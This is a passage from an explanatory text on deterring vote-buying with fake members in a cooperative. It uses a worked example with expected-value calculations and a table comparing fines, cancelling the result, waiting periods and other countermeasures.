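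This calculation is too optimistic when Carl can buy many votes at once. Suppose he knows his side will lose by 45 votes to 55. One extra vote would be worth nothing to him, but 11 would win by 56 to 55 and be worth $30,000 together, or about $2,727 each. With a 20% chance of detection, the 11 names would cost him $330 plus an expected $11,000 in fines, leaving an expected gain of $18,670. To deter him by fines alone, the cooperative would have to charge about $13,500 for each name it detected.

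It would do better to cancel the result if it finds even one sham pair. Carl then wins only if all 11 escape detection. If the chances are independent, this happens with a probability of 0.8 multiplied by itself 11 times, or about 8.6%, so the 11 votes are worth only about $2,580. A fine of a little over $1,000 per name is now enough:

| What the cooperative does after detecting a sham pair | Value of 11 votes to Carl | Fine per name needed to deter him |
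|---|---|---|
| Fines Carl but lets the result stand | $30,000 | About $13,500 |
| Fines Carl and cancels the result | About $2,580 | About $1,020 |
| Fines Carl and cancels the result, but detects all 11 or none | $24,000 | About $10,800 |

The last row shows why straw members from one family are a problem. If they all keep quiet or give the same rehearsed answers, checking more of them adds little. The chance of detection is then 20% for the whole group, so Carl has an 80% chance of keeping his $30,000.

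Canceling the result also helps only if the cooperative has not yet signed the contract. After announcing the outcome of a valuable vote, it could wait two weeks before signing and use the time to check its newest members. It could also make new members wait six months before they can vote, which would force Carl to plan ahead and pay membership fees for names he may never use. Idena similarly gave new accounts no vote until they had passed more than one round of tests.

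Eleven fines of $5,000 come to $55,000, which the cooperative may be unable to collect from Carl. Losing his own membership may worry him more, particularly if he depends on the cooperative's prices. Deposits also help, because the cooperative already holds the money.

The cooperative can also try to make extra names expensive, for example by giving votes only to members who have bought at least $2,000 of supplies in the past year. This costs honest members nothing extra, since they joined to buy supplies. But if Carl buys $30,000 a year, he can split his orders among several names and qualify them all at almost no extra cost. The rule would work better if the cooperative also checked where the goods went.

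V is often the easiest number to change. If members have to declare any financial interest in a contract, and the cooperative awards large contracts by comparing sealed bids, Carl gains much less from 11 extra votes. An iris scan that adds $30 to the price of a name may be enough to deter someone who wants free searches or a hat, but it won't deter someone who wants a $30,000 contract.
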